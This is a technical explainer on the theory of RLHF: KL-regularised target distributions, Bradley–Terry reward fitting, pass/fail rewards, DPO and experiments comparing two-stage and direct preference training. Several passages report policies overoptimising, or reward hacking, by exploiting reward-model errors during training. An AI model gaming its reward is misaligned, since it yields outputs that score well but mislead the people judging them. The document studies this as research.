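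Some evidence suggests that people choose randomly. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* cites many studies of probability matching, in which people and animals choose each option in proportion to its payoff. In one comparison, Yale students nearly always matched, while rats usually chose only the better option. But proportional choice differs from exponential choice. With payoffs of 2 and 1, matching picks the better option 67% of the time and a softmax at $\beta = 1$ picks it 73% of the time. Adding 10 to both payoffs would lower the matching rate to 52% and leave the softmax rate unchanged.

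The Gumbel argument also needs the errors to be independent. Suppose two answers are equally good, and we add a reworded copy of the first. The softmax now gives each of the three texts a probability of one third, so the first answer's content appears two thirds of the time. A real judge would misjudge both versions in nearly the same way, so they would still choose that content about half the time.

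One reply is that the argument from demonstrations does not require people to choose according to a softmax. If the learner matches the demonstrators' average features, it earns the same expected reward as they do under any reward that is a weighted sum of those features, however they made their choices. The reply is weaker for comparisons. If every answer is compared with every other equally often, the fitted scores rank the answers by their number of wins, whatever caused the errors, but the gaps between the scores depend on the curve assumed to relate those gaps to win probabilities.

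Suppose annotators click the wrong answer 5% of the time through inattention and otherwise judge perfectly. Every better answer then wins 95% of its comparisons. For any single pair, the fitted reward gap is $\ln 19 \approx 2.94$, so the target penalises a slightly clumsy answer as much as a dangerous one.

Pooling several people's judgements can also create a cycle of preferences, which no scores can reproduce. If one annotator ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score, so it predicts a 50% share of votes for each answer in a pair, but the winner of each pair actually gets 67%.

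Equal scores may be a reasonable compromise there, but pooling can mislead even without a cycle. Suppose annotators all have firm preferences, with 60% preferring one answer and 40% the other. The formula treats this disagreement as noise and fits a score gap of $\ln 1.5 = 0.405$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the target makes the majority's answer about 58 times as likely as the minority's, so it appears in 98% of the cases where one of the two is sampled. Scoring each group separately would avoid this, but someone would then have to decide how to weight the groups.

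### Uncertainty about the environment

In *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) object to the inference view itself, which they take mainly from Levine's tutorial. In that view, exponentiated rewards give the probability that an action is "optimal". They argue that this number has little to do with how likely the action is to be best, given what the agent knows.

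In their example, one action always gives a reward of 1, and a second always gives either 2 or −2. The two possibilities are equally likely, and the agent does not know which is true. All the other actions give slightly less than 1. A sensible agent tries the second action once, then keeps choosing it if the reward is 2 and switches to the first if it is −2. Averaged over the two possibilities, this agent earns 1.5 less in total than one that knew the second action's reward from the start.

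A softmax over average rewards treats the second action as worth zero. With 100 actions and $\beta = 1$, it tries that action about once in 270 attempts, even though the action has a 50% chance of being the best. Lowering the temperature makes this rarer. Even at the best temperature, the regret of soft Q-learning grows in proportion to the number of actions. Thompson sampling, which chooses each action with the probability that the agent thinks it is optimal, has a regret of 2 however many actions there are.

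O'Donoghue and colleagues propose a fix called K-learning, which keeps the softmax but adds a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried and adjusts the temperature on a schedule. In the example, K-learning's regret is at most 2.2. K-learning and Thompson sampling also solved large versions of a grid task, but soft Q-learning did not. In that task, the agent finds the reward only by moving right at every step, and each move right carries a small penalty.

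This objection applies to a way of learning. The exponential formula still gives the optimum of its objective when the rewards and transitions are known. O'Donoghue and colleagues accept that methods based on the inference view can work extremely well when exploration is not the main difficulty.

In RLHF the transitions are known exactly, and the reward model can score any answer the policy produces. The policy may still fail to find good answers that it rarely samples. The scores are also uncertain, but the reward model gives each answer a single number, with no measure of that uncertainty, so the policy has no incentive to produce the answers that would be most informative for annotators to judge.

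## The reference policy and the target of Stage 2

An entropy bonus treats all texts alike. A policy earns as much from it by spreading probability over strings of random tokens as over well-written answers, and the random strings vastly outnumber the answers. RLHF therefore usually replaces the bonus with the KL penalty to a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. For a prompt $x$, the objective is

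$$J_x(q) = \sum_y q(y)\,r(x,y) - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Dymetman traces this objective to papers on optimal control from 2005 and 2007, and its use for language models to 2019.

### The reference-weighted target

The exponential formula still applies after a change of reward. Splitting the logarithm inside the KL divergence gives

$$-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta\,\mathcal{H}(q) + \sum_y q(y)\,\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

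The penalty is thus an entropy bonus plus an extra reward of $\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for each completion. Adding the extra reward to $r$, dividing by $\beta$ and exponentiating gives the new target:

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$$

The identity for whole trajectories keeps its form:

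$$J_x(q) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q \,\|\, p^*(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

If the reference is uniform over $N$ completions, the extra reward is $-\beta\log N$ for each of them. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change the target, so the target is again proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$, as with the entropy bonus.

$Z(x)$ is now an average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the reference's own samples, so the number of possible texts no longer matters. In an earlier example, a completion that scored 10 had almost no probability because $10^{470}$ others scored zero. If the reference produces that completion once in 10,000 attempts, the target at $\beta = 1$ gives it a probability of 69%. The optimal score $\beta\log Z(x)$ lies between the reference's average reward, which a policy can get by staying identical to the reference, and the highest reward.

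Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, stress that this form comes from the objective, not from any particular training algorithm. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, requires a reference that gives positive probability to everything the policy might write, in addition to the positive $\beta$ and bounded rewards mentioned earlier.

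If the reference gives a completion zero probability, the target does too, however high the reward. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, point out that a method with this kind of target and a fixed reference can only preserve or reweight the kinds of output the reference already produces. A softmax language model never gives a completion a probability of exactly zero, so for such a model the restriction is a matter of degree. A completion with a reference probability of $10^{-12}$ has a 50% probability under the target if its reward exceeds that of all the others by $27.6\beta$.

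### The penalty token by token

The probability of a completion is a product of next-token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio between policy and reference is a sum:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_t \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The average of the left side over the policy's own completions is the KL divergence for the prompt, so the penalty on whole completions equals $\beta$ times the expected sum of the per-token log-ratios. Training code uses the per-token form. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the reward model's score arrives at the end of the completion and each token has its own share of the penalty.

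A single token's share is negative when the policy assigns the sampled token a lower probability than the reference does. Only the average over tokens sampled from the policy is certain to be zero or positive.

The soft Bellman equations change in the same way as the target, with the reference's next-token probabilities as weights:

$$V(s) = \beta\log\sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\exp(Q(s,a)/\beta), \qquad \pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\beta}\right)$$

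When the whole reward arrives at the end, $\exp(V(s)/\beta)$ is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over completions of the text $s$ sampled from the reference policy. The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each token by a factor that depends on the rewards of the reference policy's completions after that token.

### The four completions with a reference

The earlier example had rewards of $\ln 6$, $\ln 2$, 0 and 0 for AA, AB, BA and BB. Suppose the reference prefers to start with B and gives the four completions probabilities of 0.125, 0.125, 0.375 and 0.375. At $\beta = 1$ the weights are

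$$0.125 \times 6 = 0.75, \qquad 0.125 \times 2 = 0.25, \qquad 0.375, \qquad 0.375$$

They add up to $Z = 1.75$, so the target probabilities are 0.429, 0.143, 0.214 and 0.214. With the entropy bonus they were 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1.

Calculating token by token gives the same result. The reference starts with A a quarter of the time and then chooses either second token with equal probability, so the average exponentiated reward is $(6+2)/2 = 4$ after A and 1 after B. The first-token weights are $0.25 \times 4 = 1$ and $0.75 \times 1 = 0.75$, so the optimal policy starts with A with probability 0.571. After A, it chooses A again with probability 0.75, so it produces AA with probability $0.571 \times 0.75 = 0.429$.

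For AA, the log-ratios of the two tokens are 0.827 and 0.405, so the penalty is 1.232 and the net reward is $1.792 - 1.232 = 0.560$. For BA, the log-ratios are $-0.560$ and 0, so the penalty is $-0.560$ and the net reward is $0 - (-0.560) = 0.560$. All four completions have the same net reward, $\ln 1.75$, which is the optimal score. The reference policy scores 0.311, while a policy that always writes AA scores $1.792 - \ln 8 = -0.288$, which is worse than the reference.

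### The odds formula

Dividing the target probabilities of two completions cancels $Z(x)$:

$$\frac{p^*(y_1 \mid x)}{p^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

The target odds between two sequences are the reference odds times the exponential of the reward gap divided by $\beta$. In the example, the reference policy generates AA a third as often as BA. The reward gap multiplies these odds by 6, so the target makes AA twice as likely as BA.

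A completion with a higher reward can still be less likely. AA is more likely than BA only if $\ln 6 > \beta\ln 3$, or $\beta < 1.63$.

| $\beta$ | AA | AB | BA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| → 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.783 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| 1 | 0.429 | 0.143 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 2 | 0.248 | 0.143 | 0.304 | 0.304 |
| → ∞ | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

Typical RLHF settings are well towards the reward end of this scale. Çağatan and Akgün used $\beta = 0.05$ for their KL-penalised runs, with reward-model scores normalised by their standard deviation. If one response scores one standard deviation higher than another, the target multiplies its reference odds against the other by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. A lead of a quarter of a standard deviation is enough to make the two equally likely when the reference favours the lower-scoring one by 148 to 1. At this temperature,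 the target can be very far from the reference despite the penalty.

### The Bayesian reading

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis given some evidence is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The target has the same form. The reference is the prior, the exponentiated reward corresponds to the probability of the evidence, and the target is the posterior. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) makes this comparison.

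Later work builds on their reading. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof for an agent's whole trajectories and notes that it is mathematically the same as the standard justification of variational inference. Like the original derivation, this proof requires deterministic transitions. Fan describes supervised fine-tuning, in-context learning and KL-penalised reinforcement learning in one framework, where each method approximates a posterior of this general kind.

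Fan calls $\exp(r/\beta)$ a "pseudo-likelihood". It is not the probability of any observed event, but we can interpret it by imagining a judge who approves each completion with probability proportional to $\exp(r)$. At $\beta = 1$, the target is the distribution of the reference policy's completions that one judge has approved, and at $\beta = 0.05$, it is the distribution of those that 20 independent judges have all approved. RLHF has only one reward model, so setting $\beta = 0.05$ in effect counts the same score 20 times, including any errors in it.

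The reference policy is also an odd prior, because its probabilities measure how often the model writes a text rather than how likely the text is to be good. As with reasoning traces, the target keeps the reference's probability ratio between equally good answers at every $\beta$, even with a perfect reward model.

### Training without a reference

In Bayesian terms, an entropy bonus amounts to a prior under which every string of tokens is equally plausible. Çağatan and Akgün tested how well RLHF works with such a prior. They trained Pythia language models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset in at most 53 tokens. Some runs used the KL penalty, and others replaced it with an entropy bonus divided by the length of the summary. They tried six coefficients for the bonus, between 0.01 and 0.5. The rest of the training procedure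 was the same, apart from the learning rate. GPT-4o-mini then judged the summaries against the dataset's reference summaries.

The KL-penalised runs were stable at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ for all three sizes. At that rate, the entropy runs quickly overoptimised whatever the coefficient, which means that the policy raised its score by exploiting the reward model instead of writing better summaries. Lower learning rates helped only some of the models:

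- The 1B model trained stably at $10^{-7}$ and improved on the supervised fine-tuned model, but it did about as well with the entropy coefficient set to zero.
- The 2.8B model overoptimised at both $10^{-7}$ and $5 \times 10^{-8}$, and failed to beat the fine-tuned model with any of the six coefficients.
- The 6.9B model was stable at $10^{-7}$.

In the stable 1B runs the entropy bonus shrank during training, and in the overoptimised ones it grew.

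In Çağatan and Akgün's explanation, the two terms behave differently when a policy drifts. The KL penalty grows with distance from the reference and pulls the policy back. The entropy bonus is larger for less probable texts, so nothing pulls the policy back towards normal language.

No coefficient makes the entropy bonus favour fluent text over nonsense, because the bonus contains no information about which is which. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a policy that writes random tokens receives a bonus of $\ln 50{,}000 \approx 10.8$ times the coefficient. At the largest coefficient this is 5.4 standard deviations of the reward, which is a strong incentive to write nonsense. At the smallest it is 0.11, too little to offset any sizeable error in the reward model.

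Çağatan and Akgün also reversed the sign of the entropy term, so that it penalised randomness. This prevented overoptimisation in the 1B model at $10^{-6}$ with coefficients of 0.05 and 0.1, but no setting prevented it in the 2.8B model. The 2.8B policy still overoptimised when they limited how far each update could move it, even with a clipping range of $10^{-4}$ instead of the usual 0.2. The entropy term therefore seems to contribute to the problem, but removing it does not fully solve it.

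The evidence comes from one summarisation task and one family of older models, with a single run per setting. The middle-sized model may therefore have done worst by chance, but the 2.8B model's failure with all six coefficients is harder to attribute to chance. None of this conflicts with the exponential formula, which gives the optimum of an objective but does not imply that the optimum is desirable.

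### Resetting the reference

Some developers update the reference during training. They train for a while, make the current policy the new reference, and continue. If the first round reaches its optimum, the second starts from a reference that already contains one factor of $\exp(r/\beta)$ and adds another:

$$p_2(y \mid x) \propto p_1(y \mid x)\exp(r/\beta) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(2r/\beta)$$

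After $k$ rounds with the same reward model, the target is

$$p_k(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta/k}\right)$$

This is the target of a single round at temperature $\beta/k$. Two rounds at $\beta = 1$ give the four completions probabilities of 0.783, 0.087, 0.065 and 0.065, the same as one round at $\beta = 0.5$. Each reset counts the reward once more, so a developer who keeps resetting lowers the effective temperature towards zero, even though the $\beta$ in the code never changes.

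In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) derive this equivalence and then show that real training runs depart from it. They also used Pythia 1B and the TL;DR posts, but replaced the human annotators with a larger reward model so they could measure the "true" reward exactly. They compared a run with $\beta = 0.3$ and a reset every 200 steps to one with $\beta = 0.06$ and no resets. At about the point where the two should match according to the formula, their scores from the trained reward model were similar, but the run with resets had a much higher true reward.

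None of the fixed values of $\beta$ that Ackermann and colleagues tried did as well as resetting the reference. They also tried a schedule that kept the original reference and lowered $\beta$ to $\beta/i$ in round $i$, which gives each round the same optimum as resetting does. This schedule beat a fixed $\beta$ but did worse than resetting. Since the optima are identical, the difference must come from the path training takes. They suggest that, late in each round, the policy settles into a region where small changes to its parameters have little effect and the reward model is more accurate. In one run, the reward model's errors on the policy's current output did fall during this phase.

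Resets helped only some models. On TL;DR, Pythia 1B's summaries beat the dataset's own 78.1% of the time with resets, up from 62.2%. Resets also helped two of the three other models, but the largest Qwen model stayed at about 82%. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, resets did slightly better than an ordinary KL penalty for one model size and worse for two.

### Pass/fail rewards

The formulas become especially simple when an automatic checker gives each completion a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Let $a$ be the reference's pass rate on a prompt. The target multiplies the weight of every passing completion by $e^{1/\beta}$ and leaves the failing ones alone, so its pass rate $\mu$ is

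$$\mu = \frac{a\,e^{1/\beta}}{a\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - a}$$

The odds of passing are thus the reference's odds times $e^{1/\beta}$. Solving for $\beta$ gives the temperature needed for a chosen pass rate:

$$\beta = \frac{1}{\log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} + \log\frac{1-a}{a}}$$

Dymetman calculates the values for a 90% pass rate. These values and the KL divergence from the reference that the target requires both vary widely with the strength of the reference.

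| Reference pass rate | Target pass rate at $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta$ for a 90% pass rate | KL from reference at 90% | KL limit as $\beta \to 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.1% | 0.228 | 1.758 | 2.303 |
| 50% | 88.1% | 0.455 | 0.368 | 0.693 |
| 90% | 98.5% | infinite | 0 | 0.105 |

The infinite value means that the reference already passes 90% of the time, so the reward needs no weight. Dymetman concludes that a developer should choose the pass rate, estimate $a$ from a batch of the reference's samples, and derive $\beta$ from the two. Comparing models at the same $\beta$ mixes up the strength of the reward with the strength of the model. The same problem arises within one training run, because hard and easy prompts have different pass rates. A single $\beta$ then sets near-perfect targets for some prompts and modest ones for others.

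Pass rates can also measure how far a policy is from the optimum. Suppose training changes the pass rate but keeps the reference's relative probabilities among passing completions and among failing ones. Tan and Hong show that the KL divergence from the policy to the target then equals the divergence between their pass/fail distributions. If the reference passes 10% of the time and the target 90%, a policy that passes 50% of the time has a divergence of 0.511. Multiplying by $\beta = 0.228$ gives a shortfall of 0.116 in the objective. A policy with the same pass rate but different relative probabilities within either group has a larger shortfall.

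As $\beta$ falls to zero, the target's pass rate rises to 100%, unless the reference never passes. All passing completions have the same reward, so by the odds formula they keep their reference proportions at every temperature. The limit is therefore the reference conditioned on passing:

$$p_{\mathrm{pass}}(y \mid x) = \begin{cases}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)/a & \text{if } y \text{ passes}\\ 0 & \text{if } y \text{ fails}\end{cases}$$

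In one of Dymetman's examples, the reference assigns probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25 to five completions, and the first three pass the checker. The limit assigns those three probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. Anyone with the checker could sample from this distribution without training by drawing completions from the reference until one passes, which takes $1/a$ attempts on average.

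Among all distributions that always pass, this one is the closest to the reference. For any such distribution $q$, replacing $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ with $a\,p_{\mathrm{pass}}$ in the KL divergence gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{pass}}) + \log\frac{1}{a}$$

The right-hand side is smallest when $q = p_{\mathrm{pass}}$. The remaining term, $\log(1/a)$, is the last column of the table.

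It might seem simpler to skip the temperature and train the policy towards $p_{\mathrm{pass}}$ directly, but the usual objective does not allow this. The reverse KL from a policy to $p_{\mathrm{pass}}$ is infinite if the policy gives any probability to a failing completion, as every softmax language model does. A model that fails once in a million attempts gets the same infinite penalty as one that always fails, so the objective cannot tell them apart. In the other direction the divergence is finite. From $p_{\mathrm{pass}}$ to the target at temperature $\beta$ it is

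$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\mathrm{pass}} \,\|\, p^*) = \log\!\left(1 + \frac{1-a}{a}\,e^{-1/\beta}\right)$$

With a reference that passes half the time, this is 0.127 at $\beta = 0.5$ and 0.0067 at $\beta = 0.2$. Lowering $\beta$ therefore brings the target as close to $p_{\mathrm{pass}}$ as desired, but a method that minimises the reverse KL can approach $p_{\mathrm{pass}}$ only through targets with positive $\beta$.

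## Stage 2 as a projection, and what happens when it is skipped

A language model with a fixed number of parameters can express only some policies, so Stage 2 searches among those for the one with the smallest reverse KL to the target. Swamy and colleagues use this fact to ask why RLHF needs two stages, since all the information about human preferences is in the comparisons and a developer can train a policy on those directly.

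### The closest policy a network can express

Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies that the network can express. The lemma of Swamy and colleagues, for an entropy bonus and $\beta = 1$, is that

$$\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] + \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid x))\Big] = \arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

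The proof averages the earlier whole-trajectory identity over prompts. For each prompt, the objective equals $\log Z(x)$ minus the reverse KL, and $\log Z(x)$ is the same for every policy, so minimising the average divergence maximises the average objective. This holds for any set of policies $\Pi$, and also with a reference policy if $p^*$ is the reference-weighted target.

Mathematicians call the closest point in a set a projection. For example, suppose the four completions have target probabilities 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the network's choice of second token cannot depend on the first. The best such policy writes A first 81.3% of the time and A second 71.0% of the time. It produces AA, AB, BA and BB with probabilities 0.577, 0.236, 0.132 and 0.054. Its score is 2.282, which is 0.021 below the unrestricted optimum of $\ln 10$. This gap equals the policy's reverse KL to the target.

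The lemma averages over prompts because the network uses one set of parameters for all of them. If it cannot match every target, it minimizes the average error by matching the targets for common prompts more closely than those for rare ones.

### Two fits in opposite directions

Stage 1 also minimises a KL divergence, but over annotators' choices instead of completions. Suppose a fraction $\hat p$ of annotators prefer one completion to another, and the reward model predicts a fraction $P$. The divergence from the data to the prediction is

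$$\hat p\log\frac{\hat p}{P} + (1-\hat p)\log\frac{1-\hat p}{1-P}$$

The reward model affects only $P$, so minimising this is the same as minimising the Bradley–Terry loss. If 75 out of 100 annotators prefer AA to AB, the best fit has $P = 0.75$ and a reward gap of $\ln 3$.

Swamy and colleagues therefore describe RLHF as first fitting a reward to the data with a forward KL, then fitting a policy to that reward's target distribution with a reverse KL. The forward KL averages over the data, so Stage 1 can use a fixed dataset, while the reverse KL averages over the policy's own completions, so Stage 2 normally generates new text as it trains.

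### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, replaces both stages with a single fit to the comparisons. Its derivation starts by solving the formula for the reference-weighted target for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels. This matters because $Z(x)$ is the part that nobody can compute. Putting the trained policy $\pi$ in place of $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss for one comparison:

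$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

This is the reward model's loss from Stage 1, but it replaces the reward model's score with $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, known as the implicit reward. The policy serves as its own reward model, so training doesn't require a separate one or any newly generated text.

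In the example with a reference policy, the implicit rewards of AA and BA at $\beta = 1$ are the log-ratios calculated earlier, 1.232 and −0.560. Each is 0.560 below the true reward, $\ln 6$ for AA and 0 for BA, because $\log Z = \ln 1.75 = 0.560$. The gap between them is still $\ln 6$, so the policy correctly predicts that annotators prefer AA to BA six times out of seven.

The loss depends only on the gap, so it can fall even while the preferred completion becomes less likely. Developers often see this happen. Rafailov and colleagues explain it by averaging the implicit reward over the reference policy's own completions:

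$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

The average starts at zero, when the policy equals the reference, and becomes negative once they differ. Developers often create the reference by fine-tuning a model on only the preferred completions. If the reference matches the distribution of those completions, they must become less likely on average as the policy moves away from it, and the lost probability goes to other texts, which may not be in the dataset. When Rafailov and colleagues skipped this fine-tuning, the implicit reward of the preferred completions stayed above zero.

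### DPO token by token

The derivation above treats a completion as a single action. Rafailov and colleagues repeat it with each token as an action, using the soft Bellman equations, and arrive at the same loss. The soft values telescope and leave only the value of the prompt, which cancels between the two completions just as $\beta\log Z(x)$ did. The implicit reward of a single token is

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)} = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s)$$

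This is the original reward plus potential-based shaping, with the soft value as the potential. When the whole reward arrives at the end, the implicit reward of any token before the last is the change in soft value which that token causes. In the example, the soft value is 0.560 at the start and 1.386 after a first A, so the first token of AA has an implicit reward of 0.827. The second token's implicit reward is 0.405, the difference between 1.386 and the final reward of 1.792.

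A policy trained only on judgements of whole completions might therefore indicate which tokens were responsible for those judgements. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with a post about a job offer. They took a correct summary of the post and changed the salary to $250,000 and the job to a management position. A DPO-trained model gave the altered words low implicit rewards, while the rewards for the other words stayed about the same. This is one of a few hand-inspected examples, so it is only weak evidence that the method works in general.

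They also proved that searching for the completion with the highest sum of reward and $\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same as searching for the most likely completion under the optimal policy. Beam search looks for likely completions by keeping several likely partial texts at once. A DPO model's summaries won 10–15% more often when the search kept five partial texts than when it kept one. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and worse, as one would expect if the search was exploiting errors in the implicit reward.

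The token-level reading also shows that DPO has to learn soft values from the comparisons, whereas a reward model only has to score finished completions.

### When two stages and one give the same policy

Swamy and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, training a policy directly on the comparisons and training it in two stages give the same result. Their first theorem has no reference policy. The direct method maximises the Bradley–Terry likelihood with $\log\pi(y\mid x)$ as the reward, and the two-stage method fits a reward and then finds its soft-optimal policy. The theorem assumes that:

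- both methods use the same comparisons and the Bradley–Terry likelihood;
- the possible rewards are exactly the functions $\log\pi(y\mid x)$ for policies $\pi$ in $\Pi$;
- Stage 2 uses an entropy bonus with $\beta = 1$;
- every optimisation reaches its exact optimum, and that optimum is unique.

Both methods begin by minimising the same loss over the same set of functions, so the fitted reward is $\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)$, where $\hat\pi$ is the directly trained policy. Exponentiating this reward gives $\hat\pi$, whose probabilities already add up to one, so the target for Stage 2 is $\hat\pi$. Since $\hat\pi$ belongs to $\Pi$, it is the closest policy in $\Pi$ to the target, at a divergence of zero.

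The theorem holds even if the dataset is small or omits some kinds of completion, and even if the annotators' true reward is not among the possible ones. When there is more than one optimum, the two methods have the same set of optima, but in practice they may reach different ones. This exception may matter a great deal, because many rewards can fit a finite set of comparisons equally well and still score other completions differently.

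A second theorem shows that DPO and two-stage training with a KL penalty agree. It keeps the earlier conditions, with the KL penalty in place of the entropy bonus. It also requires $\Pi$ to contain both the policy that is best for the DPO loss among all policies and the one that is best for the likelihood without a reference. This extra condition is necessary because the target is now proportional to $\hat\pi$ times $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and a network that can express two policies may be unable to express their normalised product.

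Information theory supports the same conclusion. A reward model fitted to the comparisons cannot contain more information about human preferences than the comparisons do, and if anything it contains less. The policy's own samples add no new human judgements.

### The gap in practice

Companies nevertheless train their strongest models in two stages. Several comparisons have also found that online methods, which train on newly generated completions, beat offline ones, which use only a fixed dataset. Swamy and colleagues tested whether this advantage remains when the methods are otherwise as similar as possible. They used Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, the TL;DR summarisation task, and about 93,000 human comparisons.

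The policy and the reward model started from the same fine-tuned network and learned from the same comparisons. The reward model had one extra layer to output a single score. To rule out a difference between optimisers, Swamy and colleagues used DPO for the online runs too. They sampled 25 completions for each prompt, ranked them with the reward model, and trained on the best and worst as if a human had compared them. The offline and online runs used the same settings, and GPT-4o judged the results on 600 test prompts.

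Over three training seeds, the online runs beat the offline runs by 10 to 12 percentage points in winrate, and the gap stayed roughly constant with fewer human comparisons. Extra training steps did not explain the gap, since offline and online runs of equal length still differed. Online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, even though the reward model had learned from the same comparisons as that policy.

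GPT-4o's preferences did not explain the gap either. A round of online training after offline DPO also improved the policy's score on the training objective, which combines the fit to the comparisons with the KL penalty.

However, this online method differs slightly from Stage 2 as the lemma describes it, because it generates completions only once and uses the reward model's ranking but not the sizes of the gaps between scores. The experiments show that a reward model and fresh samples help, but they don't directly test whether an exact reverse-KL projection would.

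### Five explanations that fall short

One explanation is that feedback on the policy's own completions is more useful. Swamy and colleagues object that the reward model only estimates this feedback from the original comparisons. With unlimited computation, one could use the reward model to compute the soft-optimal policy by backward induction, without any samples. But nobody can run backward induction over every possible text, so samples may still be useful in practice.

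Another explanation is that DPO fails to keep the policy near the reference. Its loss constrains the policy only on completions in the dataset, while the KL penalty in Stage 2 applies to the completions the policy generates. But in earlier studies, adding an explicit reverse-KL penalty to DPO closed only part of the gap, and some offline methods with no reference policy perform well. In the experiments here, both kinds of run used the same regulariser.

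Online training might also be an easier optimisation problem. Extra examples can make a solution easier to find even if they contain no new information, as extra filled-in squares do in a Sudoku. Swamy and colleagues tested this by adding prompts from the fine-tuning dataset, which nearly tripled the online training data but barely changed the winrate.

Reward models might instead make better use of varied data. To test this, Swamy and colleagues built a narrow dataset from the fine-tuned policy's own completions, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. A round of online training still improved the policy trained with offline DPO. But online training that started from the fine-tuned policy now did only about as well as offline DPO, so the source of the completions probably accounted for part of the original gap.

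The last of the five is that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar completions. They did in these tests, but they also predicted preferences better on familiar kinds of held-out comparisons. A model without a reference policy that used its log-probability as the reward came second, and DPO's implicit reward came last. The order was the same when each model had to pick the best of many completions. Better generalisation therefore still leaves the question of why nearly identical networks, trained on the same data, differ even on familiar examples.

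### A reward may be simpler than its policy

Swamy and colleagues propose that the reward is easier to learn than its soft-optimal policy. In their maze example, a simple rule rewards reaching the exit without crossing a wall, and a few comparisons are enough to learn it. The optimal policy must give the right direction in every cell, so learning it directly takes comparisons that cover all the cells.

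The equivalence theorem does not rule this out, because converting a reward into its soft-optimal policy is much harder than the reverse, as we saw from the soft Bellman equations. If training tends to find simple functions first, Stage 1 finds a simple reward, and Stage 2 converts it into a policy using computation instead of human data. DPO must learn that policy from the comparisons alone.

A further theorem makes this more precise. Suppose Stage 1 considers only a set of simple rewards. If the network can express the target exactly, and the best directly trained policy corresponds to one of these rewards, then two-stage training gives the same policy as direct training restricted to policies that are soft-optimal for a simple reward. The only known way to impose that restriction is to train in two stages.

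Three experiments support the proposal. First, reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of many summaries almost as well as reward models the same size as the policy, and larger ones did no better. This suggests that judging a summary takes less capacity than writing one.

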